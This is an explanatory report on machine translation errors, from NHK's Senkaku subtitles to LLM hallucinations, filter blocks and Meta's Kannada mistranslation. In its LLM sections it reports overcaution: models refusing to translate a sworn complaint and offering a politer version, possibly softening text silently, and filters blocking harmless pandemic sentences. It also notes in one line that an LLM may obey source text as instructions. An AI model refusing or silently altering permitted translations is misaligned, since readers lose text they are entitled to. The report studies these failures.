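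### The Senkaku Islands in NHK's subtitles

In February 2025, subtitles from NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, referred to the Senkaku Islands by their Chinese name, the Diaoyu Islands. Japan controls these uninhabited islands in the East China Sea, but China claims them.

NHK had offered automatic subtitles on the live stream of its English-language channel since April 2020. The service generated English subtitles from the audio and translated them into other languages in real time, according to the AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). It used Google's translation system. Ukrainian, the latest addition, started on 2 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, according to ABU's *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022). The service then covered nine languages in ten versions, because Chinese was available in two scripts.

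On 10 February 2025, NHK's four o'clock news covered China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. An NHK employee noticed that the Chinese subtitles mentioned the "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" and the "Diaoyu Islands under Japanese control". NHK ended the subtitles in all languages the same day and announced this two days later. The AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025) reports that a check of the previous week had found similar cases on the previous four days. The subtitles had carried a notice that the translation was automatic and might be incomplete.

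At a press conference, NHK's president, Nobuo Inaba, called the translations unstable and the service inappropriate for NHK. He said the broadcaster urgently needed to develop its own AI translation system, according to the AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

Inaba had particular reason to be careful, because a senior NHK director had resigned five months earlier over an outside staff member's comments in a Chinese-language news programme. Inaba and three other executives gave up half their salaries for a month. NHK said the comments had violated its standards for international broadcasting, according to The Star's *NHK director resigns over Chinese staffer’s comment* (2024).

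The English subtitles had used Japan's name for the islands, and that choice was part of what NHK was saying. In replacing it, the system may have followed normal translation practice, just as translators replace "Deutschland" with "Germany", the country's English name. "Diaoyu" is the usual name in Chinese writing, so a system trained on Chinese text will tend to choose it. As with the doctor, the most common choice in the training text can become the only output. The phrase "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture" combines China's name with Japan's administrative claim, and neither government would write it.

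Even so, keeping the source's name would not always be right. If the report quoted a Chinese official, the official would have said "Diaoyu", NHK would have changed it to "Senkaku" in its English text, and the Chinese subtitle would have restored the original word. For NHK's own sentences, "Senkaku" is the faithful translation.

English-language news outlets handle the dispute differently. CNA's *Japan, China coast guards face off near disputed islands* (2026) gives both names and identifies who uses each. Wang's *Beijing fires new salvo at Tokyo with documentary on disputed Diaoyu Islands* (2026), in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, has only the Chinese name in its headline. A system trained on both would have no neutral majority usage to follow. Giving both names is the most neutral option, but it adds a name the speaker didn't use and takes up space in a live subtitle.

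A fixed list of approved translations for sensitive names would have been a smaller remedy than closing the service. It would have prevented the error in these islands' name, but not errors in names missing from the list. When NHK closed the service, viewers who read Ukrainian or Thai also lost their subtitles, though no one had reported this error in those languages.

### Following usage or showing the choice

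Prates and colleagues expect any tool that learns from society's texts to retain some of society's bias, but ask that it reflect "at most the inequality existent in society". By this standard, a tool may use "he" for most engineers, and it is biased only if its share of "he" exceeds the share of men in the job. This gives developers a measurable target and readers a single, ordinary sentence that is right more often than wrong.

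It is not always clear which employment figures the output should match, because a Hungarian sentence translated into English could describe a worker in either country. This is one reason to compare the output with both sets of statistics, as Farkas and Németh did. There is also no good way to match the figures. A system that always picks the likelier pronoun exaggerates the gender imbalance, and one that picks at random makes more errors. Even if the output matched the figures perfectly, the pronoun could still be wrong for the particular doctor in the sentence.

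The other view is that a translation should leave open what the source left open. Prates and colleagues also support this where the language allows it, and consider keeping a neutral text neutral in English a valid aim. Google's two translations follow the same principle, as do news reports that give both names for the islands.

Neutral wording can also remove information. Hindi often marks a person's gender on verbs and adjectives, even where the pronoun doesn't show it. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) tested translation into English with 704 Hindi sentences containing such cues. It notes that some researchers want more gender-neutral translation and others want gender preserved. The two aims conflict only if developers apply one of them to every sentence. "They" suits the Turkish doctor, but it would omit a woman's gender where the Hindi verb makes it clear.

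Showing the alternatives is the better default for gender and disputed names when there is room, because the reader may know which one is right when the system doesn't. Otherwise the system has to guess. Spanish grammar requires "el doctor" or "la doctora", for example, and a subtitle may have space for only one name. Following the majority is at least defensible in such cases. That doesn't excuse the Instagram translation, because English grammar didn't require a noun after "Palestinian".

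## Translation by large language models, 2023 to 2026

Developers built most of the systems described so far solely for translation. Since 2023, general-purpose large language models have done more and more translation. They seldom invent whole sentences in languages with plenty of text, but in some languages with little text they still do so often, and they also make mistakes that older systems couldn't, such as apologising to the reader instead of translating.

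### How the training differs

ALMA-7B-R, a translation model with 7 billion parameters, is an example of how developers turn a general LLM into a translator. According to *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025), its developers started from Meta's Llama 2 and continued training it on text in several languages. They then trained it on sentence pairs, and finally on examples of better and worse translations of the same sentence. Adapting an LLM takes far less parallel text than training a large multilingual translation system.

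A developer who needs only a small parallel corpus can select good sentence pairs, which should limit the damage from mismatched ones. The model learns mostly from ordinary text, where a neutral sentence seldom comes with an obscene "translation". But it also learns many facts and phrases from this text, so it has more plausible material to add to a translation.

Developers of general chat models also train them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The translation then depends on the source text, the wording of the request and what the developer regards as harmful.

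Google presented its move to Gemini in December 2025 as an improvement for idioms, local expressions and slang. In Yao's example, the Spanish translation of "stole my thunder" means "stole all the limelight". Older systems often made errors with unfamiliar or informal words, so this is a sensible area to improve. The announcement includes no figures for invented or offensive output.

Other companies have released LLMs built for translation. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ByteDance's Seed-X, from July 2025, and Tencent's Hunyuan-MT, from September. Meta released models built on Llama 3 in March 2026. According to *Omnilingual MT*, the versions with one to eight billion parameters translated at least as well as a general LLM with 70 billion. *TranslateGemma* announces a family of freely downloadable models from Google. Google had also trained them on nearly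 500 additional language pairs for which it did not yet have confirmed test results, which shows that developers can add languages faster than they can check them.

### Pandemic texts in 36 languages

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with translation services on texts about COVID-19. They used 2,100 sentences from TICO-19, a public collection created in 2020 for languages that aid organisations were likely to need. The 36 languages tested range from Spanish and Hindi to Dinka, which is spoken in South Sudan. Each system translated both from and into English.

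The researchers tested Google and Microsoft in 2023, 2025 and 2026. In 2026 they added three versions of OpenAI's GPT (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They considered a system usable in a language if it scored at least 30 on BLEU and at least 45 on chrF++, a 100-point measure that compares letters as well as words with a human translation.

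Google had the highest scores for most languages in both directions. The LLMs did well in the large languages, and GPT-5.4 was the best system for translating into about half of them. The chrF++ scores below are for translation into English.

| Source language | Google | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 76.8 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Kurdish (Sorani) | 57.1 | 60.7 | 49.5 |
| Tigrinya (Ethiopian) | 53.7 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
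| Nigerian Fulfulde | 47.3 | 42.4 | 35.9 |
| Kanuri | 46.3 | 32.2 | 31.3 |
| Dinka | 33.6 | 30.7 | 18.7 |

Some of the low GPT scores are partly due to a content filter that blocked translations, which counted as blank.

Overlap scores don't distinguish awkward translations from dangerous ones, so four evaluators also graded samples of English output from Microsoft and Gemini. They compared each translation with the original English sentence and gave it 1 to 5 points. The lowest grade was for critical errors, which included misleading, insulting and incomprehensible translations.

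| Source language | Critical errors, Microsoft | Critical errors, Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0–2.4% | 0–2.4% |
| Lingala | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Tigrinya (Eritrean) | 11.3% | 6.6% |
| Dinka | Not supported | 38.1–59.5% |

All four evaluators graded the same 42 sentences per system for Hindi and Dinka. None found more than one critical error in the Hindi samples, while their counts for Dinka ranged from 16 to 25. The samples are small, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, but the gap between the two languages is much larger.

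Bansal and colleagues also read some of the worst translations. Gemini translated a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap as saying that people "should be killed immediately". The original mentions the "killing action" of the chemicals, so the model may have recognized the word for "killing" and made up the rest. GPT-5.4-mini turned Dinka advice on testing patients with a fever into "People are lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred". From Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o rendered "since you have a fever" as "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray".

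These outputs resemble the prophecies of 2018, but the source sentences were ordinary medical text rather than repeated syllables. The study doesn't trace the invented text to training data, though scripture is a plausible source for the prayer.

Other invented translations looked plausible and could mislead a reader. Gemini translated a Fulfulde sentence about ways to measure mortality as "Many tricks are being used to inflate the death toll". An aid worker who monitored local posts with it might conclude that a conspiracy theory was spreading.

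Some LLMs sometimes gave no translation instead of inventing one. Claude declined to translate 62% of the sentences from Dinka, often explaining that it didn't know the language reliably. Gemini returned nothing for 55% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Dinka and 79% of those into Kanuri. A refusal doesn't help a doctor, but it is safer than a fluent translation about something else. GPT-4o and Claude also showed the old fault of repetition, sometimes repeating the same few syllables over and over in translations into Fulfulde.

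Several features of the study limit what it shows about LLMs in general. Gemini and Claude were tested only in small, cheap versions, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning to save time and money. Stronger versions might do better. The test sentences had also been public for six years, so some systems may have trained on them. The researchers suspected this because scores for Spanish were unusually high. Such overlap would raise scores most for the large languages and exaggerate the gap between them and Dinka. The researchers collected the violent and religious examples in a preliminary reading, so the examples don't show how often such output occurs.

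### Services that get worse

Users of a translation service usually don't learn when the company changes the system behind it. The repeated tests of Google and Microsoft show that such changes can lower quality. These are some of the larger or more typical changes in chrF++ scores.

| Service and direction | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, English to Pashto | 46.6 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
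| Microsoft, English to Lingala | 59.0 | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Google, Somali to English | 57.5 | 37.1 | 59.4 |
| Google, English to Tamil | 54.2 | 56.1 | 53.1 |

In 2025 Microsoft's translations from English into almost every language got worse, with especially large falls in Arabic, Indonesian, Malay and Pashto. Nearly all languages improved again in 2026, though Pashto recovered only a fifth of what it had lost. Google's translations from Somali lost 20 points and then regained them. A hospital that tested the service in 2023 and relied on that result in 2025 would have been using a much worse system than the one it tested.

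Google's scores for the larger languages fell slightly in 2026, a few months after it introduced Gemini. It is unclear whether Gemini produced the tested translations, because the researchers used Google's paid interface for developers, whereas the announcement concerned the Translate app, the website and Search. The study therefore can't cleanly separate "Google Translate" from "LLMs". The scores also don't measure whether invented content became more or less common between the tests.

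### Harmless sentences stopped by a filter

OpenAI's content filters, which are meant to stop hate speech and similar material, blocked 4% to 34% of the pandemic sentences when the affected models translated from eight languages into English. Claude and Gemini did not have this problem. The table shows how many of the 2,100 sentences the filters blocked in four of these languages.

| Source language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
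|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 112 | 107 | 111 |
| Luganda | 381 | 383 | 386 |
| Lingala | 578 | 574 | 563 |
| Nigerian Fulfulde | – | 91 | 558 |

Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters misjudged harmless text or the models had produced hateful mistranslations. In Hausa, Luganda and Lingala, three models of differing quality lost almost the same number of sentences to the filters. If mistranslations had set off the filters, the weaker models should have lost more. The filters probably reacted to the source text, which was the same for all three. The remaining Luganda translations were also fairly good. Excluding the blocked sentences raises GPT-5.4's chrF++ score from 48.0 to 56.8.

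For Fulfulde, however, GPT-5.4-mini lost six times as many sentences as the full model, so the smaller model's output may have been part of the cause. Both explanations can therefore be right, for different languages.

A filter that blocks harmless text by mistake does the same harm as a word list that flags a medical term, except that the reader gets no translation. These mistakes affect people who already have few alternatives. In this test, a Lingala speaker using GPT-5.4 would have lost more than a quarter of the sentences.

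### Comments, apologies and refusals

An LLM trained to be a helpful assistant may add comments to a translation instead of giving only the translation. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) gives examples collected at Language Weaver, the machine translation business of the language company RWS. Asked to put "1/3" into Japanese, one model returned a note that no translation was needed because this was a fraction, followed by a Japanese way to write it. Other outputs had a phrase such as "Certainly!" before the Italian translation.

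A person reading a translation in a chat window can ignore the extra words. They do more damage when software inserts translations directly into a website or subtitles, because the model's remarks become part of the text. Telling the model not to comment helps only partly. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) used prompts that asked for the translation alone or clearly implied it. Gemini still often supplied several versions, or spelled out the pronunciation of a Chinese translation in Latin letters. GPT-4o produced less extra text.

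Models also refuse to translate some text because of their safety training. Vasileva and Sim found refusals that cited vulgar language, threats or copyright. One source sentence was a user's complaint, with swear words, about a file that wouldn't open. The model replied that it didn't "feel comfortable" translating the phrase and offered to help with "a more polite version".

For readers who need to know what an abusive message says, a refusal or a softened version can do more harm than added toxicity. A refusal at least shows them that something is missing, but if the model softens the message without saying so, they have no reason to check the translation. Vasileva and Sim document the offer of a softer text but don't measure how often models soften one without saying so. Tests made only of harmless sentences can't detect this either, because they contain nothing to soften.

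When the researchers behind *Translate, then Detect* replaced Llama 3 with an LLM tuned for translation, refusals fell most in languages with more text.

An LLM receives its instructions and the source as one piece of text, so it can also follow the source as an instruction instead of translating it.

Researchers disagree about which translation failures to call hallucinations. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts refusals, irrelevant text and output in the wrong language, because the model failed to follow the instruction to translate. Wu and colleagues also include text left untranslated. An older definition covers text with little or no relation to the source, which includes an apology in place of a translation but not a correct translation into the wrong language. Hallucination rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

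### Additions that fit the sentence

The hardest additions to notice are only a few words long. Vasileva and Sim give an English sentence saying that "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" threatens world peace. The Dutch translation attributes the programme to North Korea, although the source sentence doesn't name a country. The model added the one it evidently associated with such statements. This is harmless if the article was about North Korea, but if it was about Iran, the translation attributes the threat to the wrong government.

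Using "he" for a doctor of unstated sex is a similar error, but in Turkish-to-English translation there is at least a reason to choose a gender. That reason doesn't apply in Dutch, which has a word for "its". Wu and colleagues found a similar error in which the translation added the name of a business. Someone wrote in English that they had got a TV box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation said they had bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

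Good human translators also add words that have no counterpart in the source. One LLM translated "A&E", the British term for a hospital's emergency department, as "pronto soccorso", the ordinary Italian term, and "Al's was around the corner" as a sentence about Al's shop. Vasileva and Sim regard such additions as good translation, because Italian readers might not understand the bare abbreviation or name. Deleting every added word would make these translations worse.

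Researchers tried two ways of finding unwanted additions. One was a network trained to estimate translation quality, with extra training on artificial examples of added text. The other was a program that tries to match each word of the translation with a word in the source and flags two or more neighbouring words that have no match.

The hardest test had 197 English–Italian translations, 22 of which contained a small addition.

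| Method | Additions found | Additions missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality network | 4 | 18 | 0 |
| Word matching | 17 | 5 | 59 |

The word matcher missed single-word additions, such as the Italian for "breathtaking" added to a plain mention of a view. Lowering the limit to one unmatched word would have caught them but produced too many false alarms. Many of the existing alarms arose because the two languages use different numbers of words for the same meaning. "Get", for instance, became three words in Italian, "avranno a disposizione", which the program failed to match. Only 3 of the 59 false alarms clearly came from a helpful explanation.

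The same program was much better at finding comments. It found all 695 artificial examples in which a phrase like "Here is a possible translation" came before the Italian, while the quality network found only 22% of them. A service can therefore remove most of these comments fairly easily, but it will have trouble removing "North Korea" without also removing useful words.

A larger collection of real examples may help developers detect hallucinations. For *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the hallucinated words in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs. Developers can use these word-level marks to train detectors for small additions as well as whole invented sentences.

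### How often it happens in well-resourced languages

Wu and colleagues searched for hallucinations in some 16 million translations. Four LLMs (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini) each translated about 4 million English sentences into one of 11 widely used languages. Three other LLMs judged the results, and linguists checked the translations that at least two of the judges flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 hallucinations, or about one in 3,000 translations.

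That rate is close to the one in 4,400 that Guerreiro and colleagues found with a German–English system in 2022. The comparison is rough because both figures are minimums and Wu and colleagues also counted output in the wrong language. The kind of failure depended heavily on the model. Invented additions made up 69% of the cases from Qwen3-Max, while about two thirds of those from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini were in the wrong language, often one closely related to the correct language, such as Spanish instead of Portuguese.

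The rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, or one in 400. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters and rose again for longer texts. Very short texts give the model little context, which is a particular problem for headlines, product titles and comments.

The researchers then gave the 5,435 difficult sentences to 17 LLMs. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o did best, with hallucinations in 33% to 34% of the translations, and Seed-X did worst, with 84%. The rates are this high because the test contained only sentences that at least one model had already failed on, and they do not measure how often the models hallucinate in everyday use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were also two of the three judges, which may have helped their scores.

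Tang and colleagues measured rates for ordinary news text with ALMA-7B-R. The model translated about half a million English sentences into each of five languages, and software compared the meaning of each translation with that of its source.

| Target language | Hallucinations found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| German | 39 | 0.01% |
| Czech | 179 | 0.04% |
| Russian | 196 | 0.04% |
| Icelandic | 388 | 0.08% |
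| Chinese | 2,192 | 0.46% |

Chinese had by far the highest rate here, but in the study by Wu and colleagues it had the fewest cases of all 11 languages, 51 compared with 1,025 for Portuguese. So the target language alone doesn't determine the risk, and a rate measured with one model may not hold for another. In ALMA's output, quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capital letters made hallucinations more likely.

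### Training a model on its own inventions

Tang and colleagues used these errors to improve the model. They had ALMA translate between 2 and 10 million more sentences per language and collected the hallucinations. For each hallucination, they generated 40 other translations of the same source sentence and kept the one closest to the source in meaning, if the detector did not flag it. This produced pairs of good and bad translations without human labelling.

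The model then learned to prefer the good one. In a simplified form, the training program minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}{p(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

β controls how strongly the model responds to the difference. With β set to 1, L is the negative logarithm of the good translation's share of the combined probability. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model gives the hallucination a probability of 0.04 and the good translation 0.01. The good translation's share is then 0.2, and L is 1.61. If training swaps the two probabilities, the share rises to 0.8 and L falls to 0.22. A second part of the training rewards the good translation directly, so the model can't succeed merely by making both translations unlikely.

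Minimum risk training, which Wang and Sennrich had used on older systems, also penalises a network's own bad translations, but the newer method concentrates on the rare cases that went badly wrong. It reduced hallucinations by an average of 96% in the five languages, and by 89% in three others for which the researchers had given no examples. Mixing in ordinary examples of better and worse translations kept general quality from falling.

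The same detector selected the training examples and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what the detector accepts. Native speakers did confirm 97% of its alarms in Chinese and 87% in German. But it flags only translations whose meaning is far from the source. It would probably miss a small, plausible invention, such as an added "North Korea", so the 96% reduction applies only to gross inventions.

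### Where invented content has decreased

The clearest gains are on the tests that earlier systems failed. Wu and colleagues report that leading LLMs had hallucination rates at or near zero on the older collections of difficult sentences. Those collections came from the failures of older networks, so the results show that LLMs don't share these weak points, but the tests may miss any that are specific to LLMs.

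*OpenWHO* (2025) directly compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with the largest No Language Left Behind system, which has 54 billion parameters, on health texts in eight languages, including Armenian, Somali and Sinhala. An automatic method sorted the errors by type. These are the average differences between the two systems in the number of errors per language.

| Type of error | Gemini compared with the older system |
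|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 15.1 fewer |
| Text not translated properly at all | 2.9 fewer |
| Addition | No difference |
| Omission | 3.9 more |
| Overtranslation | 5.5 more |

Overtranslation is wording more specific than the source, as when "got" becomes "bought". Gemini translated better overall than the older system, which should mean fewer insults, since many of the insults in earlier sections began as mistranslations. But it added content just as often and was more likely to supply details.

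Measurements of added toxicity are also encouraging but incomplete. In the *Omnilingual MT* test, the LLM Gemma 3 had fewer flagged translations into English than NLLB-200. The older type of system had slightly higher average toxicity scores when translating into English, while the LLMs had slightly higher scores when translating out of it. An average over 207 languages can hide much worse output in a few of them.

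Translating into a small language remains harder for an LLM than translating out of one. *Omnilingual MT* found that existing models' translations of Bible passages were of nearly random quality beyond the best 300 to 400 target languages, while Meta's new models stayed above that level for about 1,200. The researchers warn that their automatic scores can't establish how many of these translations are good enough to use.

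The switch to LLMs therefore makes most sense for large languages, where Google began. In Bansal and colleagues' test, every LLM translated Kanuri into English considerably worse than the Google system did.

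## How incidents are reported, explained and checked

On 15 July 2025 Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, wrote on Instagram that he was paying his respects to the late actress B. Saroja Devi. He wrote in Kannada, the state's official language. Meta automatically translated the post into English as saying that Siddaramaiah himself had died. Meta apologised two days later, but its replacement translation was also wrong.

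### A chief minister declared dead

The rest of the English text was garbled. Orie, in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*, quotes it from an Indian news channel's report, including the words "senior actress B. Took darshan of Sarojadevi’s earthly body" (darshan is a respectful viewing). The error is a mistranslation rather than an invented sentence, because the post did mention a death, a minister and an actress.

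The output suggests two faults, though Meta confirmed neither. Kannada normally puts a description such as "who died yesterday" before the name it describes, so in this post it probably stood between the minister's name and the actress's. The system seems to have attached it to the minister's. It also seems to have read the full stop after the initial "B." as the end of a sentence, which split the actress's name in two.

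On 16 July the minister's media adviser, K. V. Prabhakar, emailed Meta, asking the company to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was reliable and to work with Kannada experts on improving it. He called the translations "frequently inaccurate" and warned that many readers might not realise they were reading machine translations. Siddaramaiah published a photo of the email the next day and called the tool "dangerous".

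Meta apologised that day for "an issue that briefly caused this inaccurate Kannada translation" and said it had fixed it. The wording nearly matches its 2023 apology for the word "terrorist" in Palestinian profiles. PTI's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* attributes the mistake to a machine translation error by Meta's AI model, which only restates the problem.

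On Friday Orie looked at the post again. The new translation no longer described the minister as dead, but he was no longer the mourner either. Instead, the actress who had died "paid his last respects". Her name was no longer split, so Meta had evidently changed something, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it had changed the system or only the translation of this post. Checking other Kannada posts about a mourner and a person whose name includes an initial would have helped to show which.

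### "Forks" in place of "yes"

The best public investigation of a translation error comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that didn't know it was using translation software. In 2024 it asked people for comments on an online survey in English, and one wrote, "You misspelled YES with FORKS numerous times." Several others had also seen "forks" and "no" as the possible answers.

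Pew Research Center's *How a glitch in an online survey replaced the word ‘yes’* describes the search for the cause:

1. The company that had programmed the survey searched the code and found no "forks". Staff had also tested the survey on different devices and browsers before its release without seeing the word.
2. After more comments arrived, the company checked the code again, with the same result.
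3. An internet search turned up Reddit threads about the same fault in other organisations' surveys. The earliest known cases date from at least early 2023.
4. Nobody else at the survey company had heard of the fault.
5. The team then tried to reproduce it, guessing that a user's settings were interfering with the page. After dozens or perhaps hundreds of attempts, one employee saw "forks" in Google Chrome.
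6. On her screen some sentences also lacked their initial capitals. When she left the survey and rejoined it in the same browser, everything was normal. These clues led the team to the browser's translation function.

The code for the survey's pop-up box of extra instructions caused some browsers to identify the English page as possibly Spanish. Chrome then sometimes translated the page from "Spanish" into English. This left most of the text unchanged, but Google Translate treated "yes" as a Spanish word and mistranslated it as "forks".

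Another change shows that a false language label can distort a text's meaning even when the translation is right. A question about whether people "lean" towards the Republican or the Democratic Party became one about whether they "read" more to one of them. "Lean" is also a form of the Spanish verb "leer", to read, so the system had correctly translated a word that was mislabelled as Spanish.

"Forks" is harder to explain. Language Log's *A simple forks or no question* (2025) points out that "ye" is a Spanish name for the letter Y, which is shaped like a fork in the road, and that "yes" could be its plural. Readers of the blog were not convinced. One found a dictionary that translates "yes" simply as "Y's". Another asked a native speaker, who didn't understand how the word could mean "forks" even after the context was explained. A third noted that the error appeared only when the word stood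 alone and in the plural. Only Google could check which training pairs connect the two words.

Pew's contractor added code that stops browsers from changing the text of its surveys. It also labelled the pop-up with the language of the page, so that browsers would be less likely to offer a translation.

Pew then checked whether the error had spoiled its data. Only 0.2% of respondents had mentioned it, probably about five people, judging by Pew's other figures. Answers to the affected questions closely resembled those from the year before, when the survey didn't have the error. Fifty-three people (2%) gave up partway through, compared with 89 (4%) a year earlier. The word "no" beside "forks" had probably helped respondents, since everyone who complained had understood that "forks" meant "yes".

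Language Log confirmed that Google Translate still gave "forks" when Pew published its account in March 2025, at least two years after the first reports.

### What the companies disclosed

The table compares the responses in these two cases with some from earlier sections.

| Case | Cause the company gave | Time to repair | Later report on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, "gay", 2015 | Existing translations on the web | About two days, by one account | None known |
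| Google, "Mordor", 2016 | An automatic error | By the day after the first reports | None known |
| WeChat, racial slur, 2017 | None | At once, according to WeChat | None known |
| Google, prophecies, 2018 | Nonsense typed in by users | One example stopped working, others still worked days later | None known |
| Facebook, Xi Jinping, 2020 | Name missing from the data | More than 24 hours | None known |
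| Meta, "terrorist", 2023 | None | At least three hours, according to a user | None known |
| Meta, Kannada, 2025 | A machine translation error | New version still wrong after three days | None known |
| Google, "forks", 2023 or earlier | None in Pew's account | Still there after about two years | By Pew, not Google |

Apart from Facebook's account of the Xi error, these explanations give a general fact about the technology or nothing at all.

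These repair times are hard to compare. They start when someone noticed the error, and only the company might know how long it had existed. A company can also stop a single bad output within hours by blocking a word or correcting the translation of a phrase by hand, while retraining a network takes much longer. Most quick repairs are therefore probably patches that leave the underlying weakness in place.

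Errors that made the news disappeared fastest. The "forks" error harmed nobody's reputation, and for two years the evidence of it was mostly screenshots on Reddit. Eight cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that publicity affects how quickly an error is fixed more than the error's effects do. A wrong answer option in a survey could have distorted research that people rely on.

### Who notices an error

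Translation services usually let users rate a translation or suggest a better one. A poor rating only draws attention to an error, but a suggestion can end up in the translation, as apparently happened when Bing turned "Daesh" into "Saudi Arabia". If a company accepts suggestions quickly, it corrects more errors, but users can also manipulate its translations more easily.

Either way, a user has to notice the error first. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice errors, using 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Each visitor read four Spanish messages, with English translations, from a fictional woman who had lost something in the museum. After each message, they judged the translation and chose which of two photographs showed the place she described.

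The second and third translations contained errors. In one, "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas" ("I stepped on letters and signs in many languages") became "Write letters and signs of many languages". The correct photograph showed a floor with writing on it, and the wrong one showed sticky notes that visitors had written words on. People chose the wrong photograph significantly more often when an error changed the meaning in this way.

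Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes of meaning. Those with no Spanish noticed neither, even though English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences when the researchers prepared the test. Only 36 of the 452 visitors reported a high level of Spanish. Many of the others didn't assume that the translation was right, but they had no way to check it and no other information to rely on.

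A feedback button therefore gets the fewest useful reports from the people who most need the translation. Errors get noticed when the author sees the translation, as in Karnataka, or when the reader already knows what the text should say, as in Pew's survey. Readers also notice insults and absurdities, but not a plausible addition such as "North Korea" in a sentence about missiles, so the press will hardly ever hear of errors like that.

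### Two public databases

Two international collections try to record the incidents that become public. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms in which an AI system allegedly played a part. Anyone can submit a published report, and editors decide whether it describes a new incident or belongs to an existing one.

The AI Incident Database's *NHK viewers* covers the Japanese broadcaster's subtitles, which gave the Senkaku Islands their Chinese name. Incident 934 combines three reports and lists Google as the developer and NHK as the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use. It also lists NHK among those harmed, along with its viewers, the Japanese government, public trust in the media and relations between Japan and China. Listing the developer and deployer separately is useful because often one company makes the system and another chooses where to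 use it. The list of victims is more debatable because it includes things that the subtitles could have harmed, without evidence that they did.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies much more on automation. It collects news articles, groups those about the same event and uses AI to classify them. In the OECD's *NHK Halts AI-Driven Multilingual Subtitles Over Translation Error*, AI wrote both the summary and the reason for counting the case as an incident. The reason mentions "regulatory intervention", a detail the monitor appears to have added, since in the press accounts NHK ended the service on its own. The page labels these passages as AI-generated and warns against treating them as the OECD's official view.

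Neither collection can show how often translations go wrong. Both depend on published reports, and neither knows how many translations the services produced. The expected number of entries is roughly

$$\text{entries} = N \times e \times r$$

where N is the number of sentences translated, e is the share with a serious error and r is the share of those errors that reach the database. An example with made-up numbers shows what this can do to a comparison between two languages.

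| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences translated | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Share with a serious error | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Serious errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that reach the database | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Entries | 10 | 1 |

The small language has a hundred times the error rate of the large one but a tenth of the entries, because more journalists read the large language and more bilingual readers can recognise a bad translation. A rise in entries from one year to the next is also ambiguous, since services may have made more errors, people may have used them more, or editors may have worked through a backlog.

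The databases are better for comparing cases. They preserve reports that might otherwise disappear, and researchers can search them for errors of the same type or from the same developer.

### What providers publish about errors

Provider documents mostly describe a system's general limits. In the model card (a short description of a model's uses and limits) for its No Language Left Behind system, Meta warns that it is a research model, not meant for commercial services or for medical and legal texts. Meta has also published toxicity tests for this system and its successors that are more detailed than anything comparable from its competitors, but they cover research models. In its statement on the Kannada error, Meta did not identify the model that produced it, so a reader can't look up how that model had performed in Kannada.

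Google states that it does not guarantee the accuracy of its translations, and it requires developers who show them to users to label them as automatic. OpenAI's terms warn that output may be inaccurate and that users should not rely on it as their only source of truth. The safety reports it issues with new models, called system cards, mainly describe tests for harmful or false output in general, not for words added to a translation. DeepL, a German translation company, has published blind comparisons in which professional translators preferred its output to that of competitors. These preferences do not show how often a translation contains something that is not in the source.

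Microsoft and Amazon offer developers a filter for swear words in translations. Microsoft's service can mark or delete them, and Amazon's can replace them with a string of symbols. Unlike MinTox, these filters check only the translation, so they can also hide a swear word that was in the original text.

These documents do not report how many complaints a service received, how many it confirmed or how long repairs took. They are about checks before release, which can show that a system usually works but can't cover every sentence. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, gives an example from a Chinese university, which put up the sign "欢迎新老师生前来就餐" at its new dining hall. It welcomes new and old teachers and students to come and eat. The characters in the middle can form words in two ways:

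- 新老 / 师生 / 前来: new and old / teachers and students / come
- 新 / 老师 / 生前 / 来: new / teachers / while still alive / come

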